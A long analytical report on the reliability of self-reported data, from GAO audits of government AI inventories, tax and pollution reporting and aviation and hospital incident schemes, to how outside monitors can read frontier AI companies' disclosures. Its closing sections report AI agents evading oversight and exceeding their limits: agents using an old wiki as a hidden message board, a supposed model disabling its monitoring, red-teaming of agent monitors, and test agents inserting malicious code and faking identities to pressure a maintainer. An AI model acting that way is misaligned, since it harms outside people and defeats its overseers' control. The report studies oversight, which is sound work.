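The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined some of the first American inventories in more detail. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which had reported a total of 1,241 AI uses to the White House. Only five of the 20 supplied all the required information about every use. GAO found these problems among the others:

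| Problem | Agencies | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required information | 13 | At least 346 |
| Stage of development not among the official options | 9 | 151 |
| Research that the rules excluded | 9 | 277 |
| Entries that weren't AI | 2 | At least 15 |
| Duplicates | 4 | At least 8 |

Many of these errors look innocent. The Department of Veterans Affairs wrote "FDA approved" as a stage of development because none of the official options fit. The State Department included research projects because it expected them to come into use later.

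The excluded research made up 22% of all entries. Some of it came from NASA, which had reported 390 uses, more than any other agency. NASA left research out of its 2024 list but included it again in 2025. An entry that GAO counted as an error under the original rules could therefore have been correct three years later.

GAO called the five better inventories "comprehensive", meaning only that each entry was complete. Its auditors compared the entries with the official template. This comparison can't reveal missing systems, so an agency could pass by fully describing one system and leaving out 99 others. The GovAI Coalition's checks on vendor FactSheets have a similar limit.

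GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. When the Department of Homeland Security sent its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, GAO still found gaps.

### Omissions and false nil returns

Other public records can reveal omissions that a template check misses. Customs and Border Protection had described its facial recognition system elsewhere, so Lawrence and colleagues could tell that the agency had left it out of its list of AI uses. The agency had listed other uses, so counting which agencies responded would not have revealed the omission. The inventory of its parent department, Homeland Security, also contained entries that weren't AI.

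GAO's tests also did not cover the housing department's doubtful nil return. GAO recorded the return, but its auditors checked entries for errors, and a nil return has no entries.

The National Science Foundation seems to have given two different answers. Lawrence and colleagues found that its public inventory listed no AI uses in late 2022, yet GAO includes it among the 20 agencies that reported uses to the White House. The foundation may have added the uses later or withheld them from the public. Across all the agencies, 353 of the 1,241 uses (28%) were absent from the public lists because agencies considered them sensitive or hadn't said whether the public could see them.

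An agency can also give a false answer without knowing it. In 2021, GAO studied 20 federal agencies that employed police officers and owned or used facial recognition. Most didn't track which systems owned by states, companies and other outsiders their employees used. An official who searched such an agency's records would have found no use of outside systems to report. GAO told 13 agencies to start tracking this use, and ten had done so by November 2023.

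### When someone else reports the same fact

Tax authorities have long dealt with inaccurate self-reports. An American employer sends the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a record of each worker's wages, so a worker who reports a lower figure is likely to be caught. But nobody sends a similar record for much of a self-employed plumber's income.

According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when third parties report most of it to the IRS, and about 55% when third parties report little or none of it. The IRS says compliance is even higher when the payer also withholds the tax.

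Honest mistakes may explain part of the gap between 1% and 55%, because business accounts are more complicated than a wage slip. But honest mistakes should lead people to report too much as well as too little. In audits of people who ran their own businesses, about 65% had reported too little business income, by an average of $13,500, while only 7.5% had reported too much, by an average of $3,500. This imbalance suggests that many business owners knew the IRS had no other record of their income and took advantage of it.

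These figures come from audits of randomly chosen tax returns. Auditing only suspicious returns would overstate dishonesty, and auditing only volunteers would probably understate it. Random audits also reach people who claim to have nothing to report. Of an estimated 1.9 million taxpayers who reported losses or no income, about 37% moved into a higher income bracket after the IRS checked.

California could check its own nil returns in the same way. In the second survey, 171 agencies ended up reporting no high-risk systems. Suppose 17 of those answers (about 10%) were false, and the state thoroughly inspected 30 of the 171 agencies at random. The inspectors would have about a 3% chance of missing all 17. If they found nothing, the state could be fairly confident that fewer than a tenth of the nil returns were false.

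That calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every high-risk system they examine. Ordinary tax audits, by comparison, seem to miss nearly half of the tax lost through individual underreporting. The IRS's estimate of that loss rises from $145 billion to $278 billion a year when it adjusts for what its best examiners would have found in every case. If California's inspectors missed half of the false answers they examined, the chance of finding none would rise from 3% to about 20%.

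Even the IRS estimate is uncertain. GAO notes that the agency hasn't studied why its auditors miss so much, and IRS officials don't know whether the adjustment is too large or too small. The evidence is also ageing. IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) says the figures for recent years mostly assume that people's honesty hasn't changed since earlier audits, many from 2014 to 2016. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that the IRS delayed an update due in autumn 2025.

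A government could create something like a wage record for AI by requiring vendors to report which public bodies buy their products. The reports would give the government questions to ask, and the officials answering would know that the vendor had reported the purchase. They would not reveal systems that agencies built themselves or show how staff used the products.

### Reports that pollution monitors can test

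Researchers can check a factory's self-reported emissions by measuring the air nearby. American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these reports with readings from government pollution monitors. Factories reported large falls in their emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls in the air.

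A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and other factories, so a mismatch doesn't prove that any particular factory misreported. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore checked the reported numbers against Benford's law. Under this pattern, which appears in many large sets of measurements, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. People who invent or guess numbers often fail to reproduce it. The monitor readings suggested that the reports should follow the pattern too, but the reports for lead and nitric acid did not.

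*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It reports that the first digits of total releases from 7,684 sites closely followed Benford's law, and treats this as evidence against widespread errors or manipulation. But totals that combine many chemicals could hide a problem with one of them. The test also can't detect consistent understatement. If every factory reported exactly half of its true emissions, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by the same amount preserves the pattern. Only outside measurements, such as monitor readings, could reveal that the totals were too low.

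Reports can become more accurate without stronger enforcement. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used Benford's law to study a 2001 change in the federal rules on lead. Reports became more accurate even though the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently fallen. Zahran and colleagues suggest that factories had invested in new procedures to meet the rule, and that the public had become more aware of the dangers of lead. If they are right, some of the earlier inaccuracy came from poor measurement, which better procedures can correct without larger fines.

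### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit helps only if the auditor is willing to report bad news. In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in an experiment with 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

About half the factories kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

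Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new system combined random assignment of auditors, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses. It reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories in it also cut their pollution. Because the experiment introduced these changes together, it can't show which mattered most.

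This is another reason to be cautious about the mostly reassuring bias audits published under New York City's hiring law, because employers hire the auditors.

### Estimating what nobody listed

Audits test only the answers of the organisations they reach. An analyst can estimate how many systems are missing across a whole government with the two-list method that ecologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose a register contains 60 AI systems. Researchers search contracts, court cases and news reports and find 40, of which 12 are also in the register.

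The general formula is:

**estimated total = systems in the first list × systems in the second list ÷ systems in both**

Here the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200 systems, so the register's 60 systems are 30% of it. The two lists together contain 88 different systems (60 + 40 − 12), which leaves an estimated 112 in neither.

The estimate is imprecise because a small overlap depends heavily on chance. An overlap of 12 is reasonably consistent with totals from about 140 to 350. Matching errors also affect the estimate. If the register and the contracts used different names for four of the shared systems, the researchers would count an overlap of only eight and estimate a total of 300.

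A more serious problem is that some systems may have no chance of appearing on either list. Suppose the government also runs 100 secret fraud-detection tools that never appear in a register, a public contract or a news report. The true total is then 300, but both lists and their overlap stay the same, so the formula still gives 200. The register appears to cover 30% of systems when it covers 20%. The method can estimate how many discoverable systems each list missed, but not how many systems were undiscoverable.

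Well-known systems tend to appear in both lists, which also makes the estimate too low. Separate estimates for well-known and obscure systems can reduce this error, but each group must contain enough systems.

The method gives an unreliable estimate for California because the two lists being compared are not independent. The state's second inventory listed six systems in use. CalMatters had already named two of them, and Copeland and Glaberson later named two others that were missing. Treating those four as a second list gives an estimated total of 6 × 4 / 2 = 12. But the CalMatters article may have prompted two of the inventory's entries, and Copeland and Glaberson mentioned the other two systems because the inventory omitted them.

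A better second list would come from inspectors who choose offices at random and examine all the software staff use there. They could find obscure systems that no journalist had noticed, and also secret ones if the government gave them access to the offices that run them.

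## What makes people and organisations report their own incidents?

The true number of incidents is even harder to establish than the true number of AI systems. An inspector who doubts a department's inventory can visit its offices and look for missing systems, but an incident is usually over by the time anyone asks about it and may have left no trace. People also have more reason to keep quiet about incidents, because reporting a harm, failure or near miss they were involved in can mean admitting a mistake.

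Three things have to go right before a report arrives:

**share of incidents reported = share noticed × share of those recognised as reportable × share of those that someone reports**

If hospital staff notice half of all incidents, recognise half of those as reportable and report half of those, the hospital hears about one incident in eight. A promise not to punish anyone mainly increases the share of recognised incidents that staff report.

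### A scheme that pilots didn't trust

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, a widely admired incident-reporting scheme, grew out of a plane crash. On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

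The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in May 1975. It promised not to discipline pilots or air traffic controllers who filed a report on time, except in cases such as crimes, accidents and gross negligence. The main pilots' union was sceptical and wanted a third party to handle the reports, according to the official FAA chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a blog post by a former controller.

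The programme failed. Linda Connell, who later ran its successor, told General Aviation News (2012) that nobody submitted any reports. But Eisenbraun wrote in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) that reports rose about tenfold under the successor, which implies that the original programme received a few. Pilots and controllers distrusted the FAA partly because they believed it had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near misses.

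The FAA then asked NASA to run the scheme, because NASA already studied human error in aviation and had no power to punish pilots. Aviation groups agreed to recommend the scheme to their members after some small changes, such as removing the names of airlines and aircraft models from the data. The scheme opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to its first manager, Charles Billings.

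### What happens to a report

Anyone can report a safety problem, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the main steps:

1. The reporter fills in a form, with a name and contact details on a detachable strip.
2. Two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it.
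3. The analysts match it with other reports of the same event, and may telephone the reporter with questions.
4. They send the strip back as proof of filing, remove anything else that could identify the reporter, and destroy the original.
5. They add the most useful reports to a public database.

Pilots who accidentally break a rule can avoid a fine or licence suspension from the FAA by reporting the violation to NASA within ten days. The FAA may still record the violation. The protection doesn't apply if the violation involved a crime or an accident, if it showed that the pilot was unqualified, or if the pilot had another recorded violation in the previous five years.

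The FAA pays for the scheme, and processing the forms costs about $3 million a year. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* forecasts about 126,000 reports a year, or about $24 each. Reporters also spend about half an hour of unpaid time on each form. At the wages NASA assumes, reporters' time is worth about $3.2 million a year in total, slightly more than the processing cost.

NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The monthly figure is slightly high, since NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) lists 8,846 reports for February 2026 and 9,881 for April. NASA doesn't verify the reports. They are better for finding hazards than for counting them, because a single honest report can reveal a hazard such as a badly drawn chart.

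### Which features made a difference?

The transfer of aviation incident reporting from the FAA to NASA is the best evidence that it matters who runs a reporting scheme. Both agencies' schemes promised immunity, but only NASA's received many reports. The comparison isn't perfect, because NASA's scheme also had stronger promises of confidentiality and the support of the aviation groups. Still, it shows that immunity wasn't enough when pilots had to report their own mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences.

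The evidence on immunity itself is weaker than its reputation suggests. Eisenbraun reports that an earlier FAA scheme for near misses collapsed after the agency withdrew immunity. But this account comes from people who were defending immunity before Congress in 1979, and the dates are uncertain. They said the FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, but according to the FAA's chronology, the policy lasted from 1968 to the end of 1971.

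Those witnesses were responding to Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, who wanted to abolish immunity but keep reporters anonymous. Bond said that immunity had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. But a study of the reports found that only about 3% concerned matters the FAA might punish. Most reporters apparently had no violation to excuse, though some may have filed just in case.

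Under a compromise, from 1979 a report protected only the person who filed it. Previously, one report had protected everyone involved in an incident. The president of the controllers' union had warned that controllers would be reluctant to report if doing so could get colleagues into trouble.

Later reporting is consistent with that warning. Controllers supplied 44.5% of the reports in the scheme's first three years, or about 2,000 a year. According to *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012), they never sent NASA more than 1,689 a year directly from 2001 to 2011. By the end of the 2000s, they accounted for about 1% of all reports. The new rule may not be the main reason for the decline, because the government fired about three-quarters of controllers after a strike in 1981, which probably damaged trust. But NASA was still independent and kept names confidential, so those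 two features don't guarantee reports.

Controllers' reports recovered after the FAA, which both employs and regulates controllers, introduced a separate non-punitive programme in 2008. The programme came with a labour agreement, and local committees investigate and resolve the problems that controllers raise. In 2010 NASA received 8,474 controllers' reports through the programme, and controllers' share of all reports rose to about 10%. Some of the jump is artificial, because NASA began processing copies of the programme's reports only in November 2009. But *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety*, published by the controllers' union NATCA, later reported that more than 60% of the 21,462 eligible staff had filed at least one report. The agreement with the employer seems to have brought in reports that an independent outside scheme alone had not.

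Employers now matter for pilots' reporting too. NASA expects about 85% of its aviation reports to arrive through airlines, which collect them on their own forms and forward them electronically. This makes reporting easier because nobody has to describe the same event twice. But today's total is a weaker measure of trust in NASA than the early totals were, because most reporters have already told their airline.

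No one seems to have tested whether feedback to reporters brings in more reports, although it gets credit for the scheme's success. Feedback clearly makes the reports more useful. In one early case, NASA received a report that controllers near Las Vegas had assigned a pilot an altitude of 3,500 feet where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. It was the second such report, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter that is read more than 1.5 million times a year.

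Extra funding can't explain the growth in reports. Connell told InvestigateWest that the scheme's budget had been flat since 1997 while reports reached record numbers, and that staff fully processed only 20% of them.

### What doctors and hospitals leave out

Doctors usually get nothing for reporting a side effect, whereas pilots who report a mistake may avoid a fine. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared official reports of drug reactions with the reactions researchers detected in other ways. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises the results, which include 43 estimates of the share of reactions that went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and half of the estimates fell between 82% and 98%.

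*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* says the researchers in those studies found the missing reactions by monitoring patients in hospitals and general practices. The 94% figure can include many mild, familiar reactions that a busy doctor would see little reason to report, but doctors often fail to report severe reactions too. Hazell and Shakir's median under-reporting rate was still 85% for particular combinations of a drug and a serious reaction. Canadian researchers counted 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them.

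Recognising a bad drug reaction and finding time to report it may be bigger obstacles for doctors than fear of blame. Blame probably isn't the main cause of low reporting, because a patient can react badly even when the doctor prescribed the right drug. Low reporting isn't inevitable, though. At one Australian centre, staff had filed reports for about 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs.

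Hospitals have more reason to fear blame for their own errors. The US health department's inspector general looked for harm among 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. It found 299 harm events and later asked the hospitals what they had recorded about them. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 154 hospitals returned surveys on 266 of the events. The hospitals had not recorded 49% of these events, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%.

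This method is stronger than comparing two incomplete lists because the investigators began with known events and traced each one. It still misses any harm they overlooked. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, hospitals also didn't investigate all the events they had recorded.

Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. These failures occurred at the second step of the formula. Immunity wouldn't have fixed them, because a nurse who thinks a bad outcome is a normal risk of treatment sees nothing to report. Clearer definitions and examples might help.

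Hospitals also fail to report some recorded events to the government. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* identified 15 recorded events that hospitals had a legal or regulatory duty to report to an outside authority, and found that they had reported only five. Because the sample is small, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. But the hospitals already knew about these events, so lack of knowledge can't explain why they didn't report them.

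Internal recording does seem to have improved. The inspector general's 2012 report found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events, according to TechTarget.

### Where reports of AI incidents come from

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on journalists rather than on the people involved. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that opened in 2020, has catalogued more than 1,000 incidents, mainly from news stories that volunteers and editors submit. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles from around the world. Developers sometimes publish accounts of their own failures, but most entries describe something that an outsider noticed and a journalist reported.

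A database built this way is useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, but not how often. A chatbot that insults a customer is newsworthy, especially if the customer takes a screenshot. A model that wrongly rejects one loan application in fifty may never make the news, because each applicant sees only one decision.

Near misses are even less likely to appear, although much of the aviation scheme's value comes from events in which nobody got hurt. If an AI company's staff stop a faulty model an hour before release, there is no victim to complain and journalists have no reason to call.

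In February 2025, the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria such as the type of harm and the system involved. It should make reports from different countries easier to compare, but it doesn't oblige anyone to submit one. The American research organisation MITRE had opened a voluntary channel in October 2024 for organisations to share anonymised accounts of attacks on their AI systems and failures in them. California, New York and the EU have since required developers to report certain serious incidents.

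Reports made through a legal channel aren't always informative. The US Food and Drug Administration receives reports of problems with medical devices, some of which contain AI. In 2024, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about devices with AI. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them (25%), but another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. A faulty scan could come from the AI, the scanner or the person using it, and the hospital reporting it may not know which.

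### Would the aviation scheme work for AI?

A government could easily copy some parts of the aviation scheme. It could pay a university or a research agency with no power to fine companies to receive reports, remove names and warn other developers. This could prevent failures like the one before the TWA crash, when one company knew about a danger and the others didn't. Other parts depend on conditions that are missing at frontier AI companies.

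Anonymity is harder to protect in AI because there are only about nine leading developers. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so NASA can remove a name and still publish a useful report. In AI, a description of an unusual training method or a recent product could identify the company, and perhaps the team. Analysts could remove those details too, but the report might then be too vague for another developer to act on.

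Commercial secrecy further discourages reporting. While a pilot describes a runway that other airlines also use, an AI engineer may have to describe unreleased technology, which could break a confidentiality agreement. Lawyers might also worry that a report would become evidence in a lawsuit, so AI companies would probably want liability protection like that given to companies that share information about cyberattacks.

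Pilots also have a licence that the FAA can suspend, so a promise not to suspend it is valuable to them. Most AI engineers have no licence, so the threat that matters to them is losing their job, and a regulator can't remove that threat just by promising not to prosecute.

The scheme that NASA runs for American railways may be a closer model. Railway companies sign agreements that protect workers from employer discipline and government penalties when they report incidents. NASA expects about 4,000 reports a year from the scheme. AI companies could sign similar agreements, but an employee would have to trust that a manager who learned about their report wouldn't find another reason to fire them.

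The biggest difference from aviation is that outsiders may never see an AI company's internal incidents. A pilot who drifts off course knows that a controller, another crew or a radar recording may reveal it, so immunity is worth having. If a model tries to disable its monitoring during a private test, only a few employees may know about it, and the only record may be a log file that the company owns. Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, a company with almost no chance of getting caught gains almost nothing from immunity.

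For this reason, if an AI scheme copied the aviation one without any outside detection, frontier companies could praise it but rarely use it. They might still report some incidents to warn others, particularly attacks by outsiders, which don't make them look careless, but they would have less reason to report their own poor judgement. Employees may be more willing to report than companies, as the aviation scheme depends on individual workers and not on airlines' official statements.

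The scheme is a better fit for organisations that use AI than for those that build the most advanced models. There are thousands of hospitals, banks and councils, and many use similar products, so a neutral agency could publish a nurse's account of a diagnostic tool without revealing the hospital. Nurses and doctors also have licences, so a regulator could offer them the kind of immunity that pilots get. But medicine's record suggests that many of them would still not recognise a failure as reportable, especially if they could not tell that the AI had caused it.

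### Why more reports can be good news

If a new reporting channel works, the number of reported incidents should rise, and people may think AI has become more dangerous. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in one year and people report 5% of them, which gives 50 reports. The next year there are 800 incidents, but a new confidential channel raises the reporting rate to 15%. The number of reports more than doubles, to 120, even though there were fewer incidents.

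A low count can be misleading for the same reason. In the early 1980s, the FAA often cited falling reports of near misses between aircraft as a sign that flying was as safe as before the controllers' strike, but near misses were actually rising. A consumer group found that many reports had never reached the agency's database. The FAA then raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its figure for 1984 from 299 to 589, according to Moore (1987) in *Aviation Safety*.

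But an organisation can also use better reporting to excuse a rise in errors. Air traffic controllers' recorded errors, which mostly involved letting aircraft get too close together, rose by 53% between the 2009 and 2010 fiscal years, from 1,234 to 1,887. The FAA said this was mostly because people and machines were reporting more of them. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) tested this against data from the centres that handle high-altitude flights, where computers had detected errors for years. Errors there had risen by 39%, from 353 to 489, so the auditors concluded that part of the overall increase was real.

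They also found that 147 of the extra errors came from a rule change. The FAA had withdrawn permission for aircraft in Southern California to land closer together than usual, and reclassified landings made under that permission as errors. Without those 147, errors outside the high-altitude centres rose by about 42%, from 881 to 1,251. Errors at the centres rose by a similar 39%, so reporting may have improved little. However, better tools for replaying radar and voice recordings may have helped investigators confirm more errors everywhere.

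The most serious errors rose by only 16% in the same year, from 37 to 43, though numbers this small can easily change by chance. Serious incidents are harder to hide than minor ones, so if reports of minor incidents triple while deaths and injuries stay the same, better reporting is a more likely explanation than a rise in incidents.

Introducing automatic detection can itself sharply increase the number of recorded incidents. Recorded incidents of aircraft flying too close together doubled to 4,394 in 2012 (Bellamy, 2013, *Incidents of Airplanes Flying Too Close Together Doubled in 2012*). The FAA attributed the increase to a system that recorded every violation of the separation rules. It had previously relied on controllers and pilots to report violations. Officials had sometimes abused the older approach. For example, managers at a Dallas/Fort Worth facility had deliberately misclassified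 controllers' errors to keep their numbers down.

The apparent trend in reporting also depends on the starting year. In 2023, NASA told Walsh that a 52% rise in reports since 2020 was a positive sign (*NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*). But the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic in 2020. The scheme received 106,087 reports in 2023, slightly fewer than the 107,879 in 2019.

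An AI incident count needs the same checks. The number of people using AI has grown quickly, so incidents per million uses would be more informative than a total. Counts from press-based databases also depend on how interested journalists are in AI that year. A company could get a steadier measure by running the same automatic check on a fixed random sample of its model's conversations every month. If voluntary reports doubled but the sample showed the same rate of failures, the company would have good evidence that its staff had become more willing to report.

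## What can self-reports tell those who monitor advanced AI?

An AI company can check its staff's incident reports against its own logs, but government officials and outside researchers usually can't see those logs. They have to consider who else could contradict the company and how much the truth would harm it.

Monitors of frontier AI companies mostly want to know five things:

| What the monitor wants to know | Who else might see it | What the truth could cost the company |
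|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Employees and invited testers | Warns rivals and may trigger safety duties |
| How staff use the models internally | Employees; computing suppliers see only the total | Reveals working methods |
| Incidents | Victims, if the harm reaches them; otherwise only employees | Lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter rules |
| Security weaknesses | Attackers and hired testers | Helps thieves as well as embarrassing the company |
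| Pace of AI-assisted research | Employees; outsiders see only the released models | Reveals research methods and may trigger safety duties |

A company has little reason to mislead people about something they can easily test. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, measured the abilities of public models without relying on the companies' reports (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They measured the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and they estimate that the length a model can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. It has reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

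Outsiders can't run such tests on a model that a company keeps to itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that one of the most useful facts METR later learned from Anthropic was the date when most employees got access to an unreleased model. Such a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only about the model before it.

### How to read silence

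Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 50% chance that a company had a serious incident last year, and a 20% chance that it would report one if it had. Out of 100 such companies, 50 had an incident. Ten of them report it and 40 stay silent, along with the 50 that had nothing to report. The monitor's estimate for a silent company therefore falls only from 50% to 44% (40 of 90). If companies reported 90% of incidents, it would fall to 9% (five of 55).

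The general formula, where *p* is the chance of an incident before the monitor hears anything and *r* is the chance that the company would report it, is:

**chance of an incident, given silence = p × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − p × r)**

| Chance of a report if there was an incident | Result if the prior chance was 50% | Result if it was 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 44% | 8% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |
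| 90% | 9% | 1% |

If a company's monitoring software detects 60% of incidents, staff recognise 80% of those as reportable, and managers report 90% of those, only 43% of incidents are reported. If the prior probability of an incident is 50% and this fairly candid company reports nothing, there is still a 36% chance that one occurred.

Monitoring software misses things. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

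Managers can also know about an incident and not report it. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did. One case can't establish a reporting rate, but a monitor who assumed a rate of 90% should probably lower that estimate.

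A company's silence is also evidence of how candid it is. Suppose a monitor thinks a company is equally likely to be candid, reporting 90% of incidents, or secretive, reporting 10%. If the prior chance of an incident in a given year is 50%, a silent year raises the chance that the company is secretive from 50% to 63%. A second silent year is therefore less reassuring than it would be from a company known to report incidents.

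Embarrassing disclosures should raise a monitor's confidence, because a secretive company would have left them out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the 186-page report Anthropic published in August 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) found it moderately reassuring that the company had volunteered so much alarming information, provided it wasn't silently omitting the worst of it. A company could appear to meet that condition by confessing to many small failures and hiding one large one, much as some polluters report most of their measures but not the ones that matter.

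### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public August report, Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

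The public statement may have been true, so it would pass a simple accuracy check. But a reader could easily have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3, and would not have learned that the company thought a figure above two was plausible.

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

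In May 2026, METR (2026) also judged that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. An outside reader can find problems like these without discovering any hidden facts.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's next assessment, for which METR had much more access to the company. Over 11 weeks from August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

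METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9, while other reasonable methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

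The August statement could still have been true. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast it would go without AI, whereas METR compared recent progress with an earlier period in which researchers already had some help from AI. The November assessment also covered later models.

METR had access to several kinds of evidence, so it could weigh the staff's impressions against the rest. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run, so a monitor who had only the poll would greatly overestimate the company's progress.

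The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

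Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because people who read what makes research faster can use it to speed up their own. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less to lose from an alarming answer. But METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

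Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's criticism may have prompted the statement, but a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors.

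### The British test incident

The pace of research is hard to measure even with full access, but it is easier to establish whether an AI agent attacked a stranger, as long as someone keeps the records.

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people and organisations. According to the institute's figures, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, it had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In ten runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

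*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The institute said no harm resulted.

This was also a self-report, because the institute had run the test with internet access on and the models' cyber safeguards off. It was unusually informative because the institute gave the number of runs as well as the number of incidents, which let readers calculate a rate. The rate applies only to that challenge and those settings, so it doesn't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

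Anthropic was already investigating four incidents of its own. In each, Claude had been taking a cybersecurity test and had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

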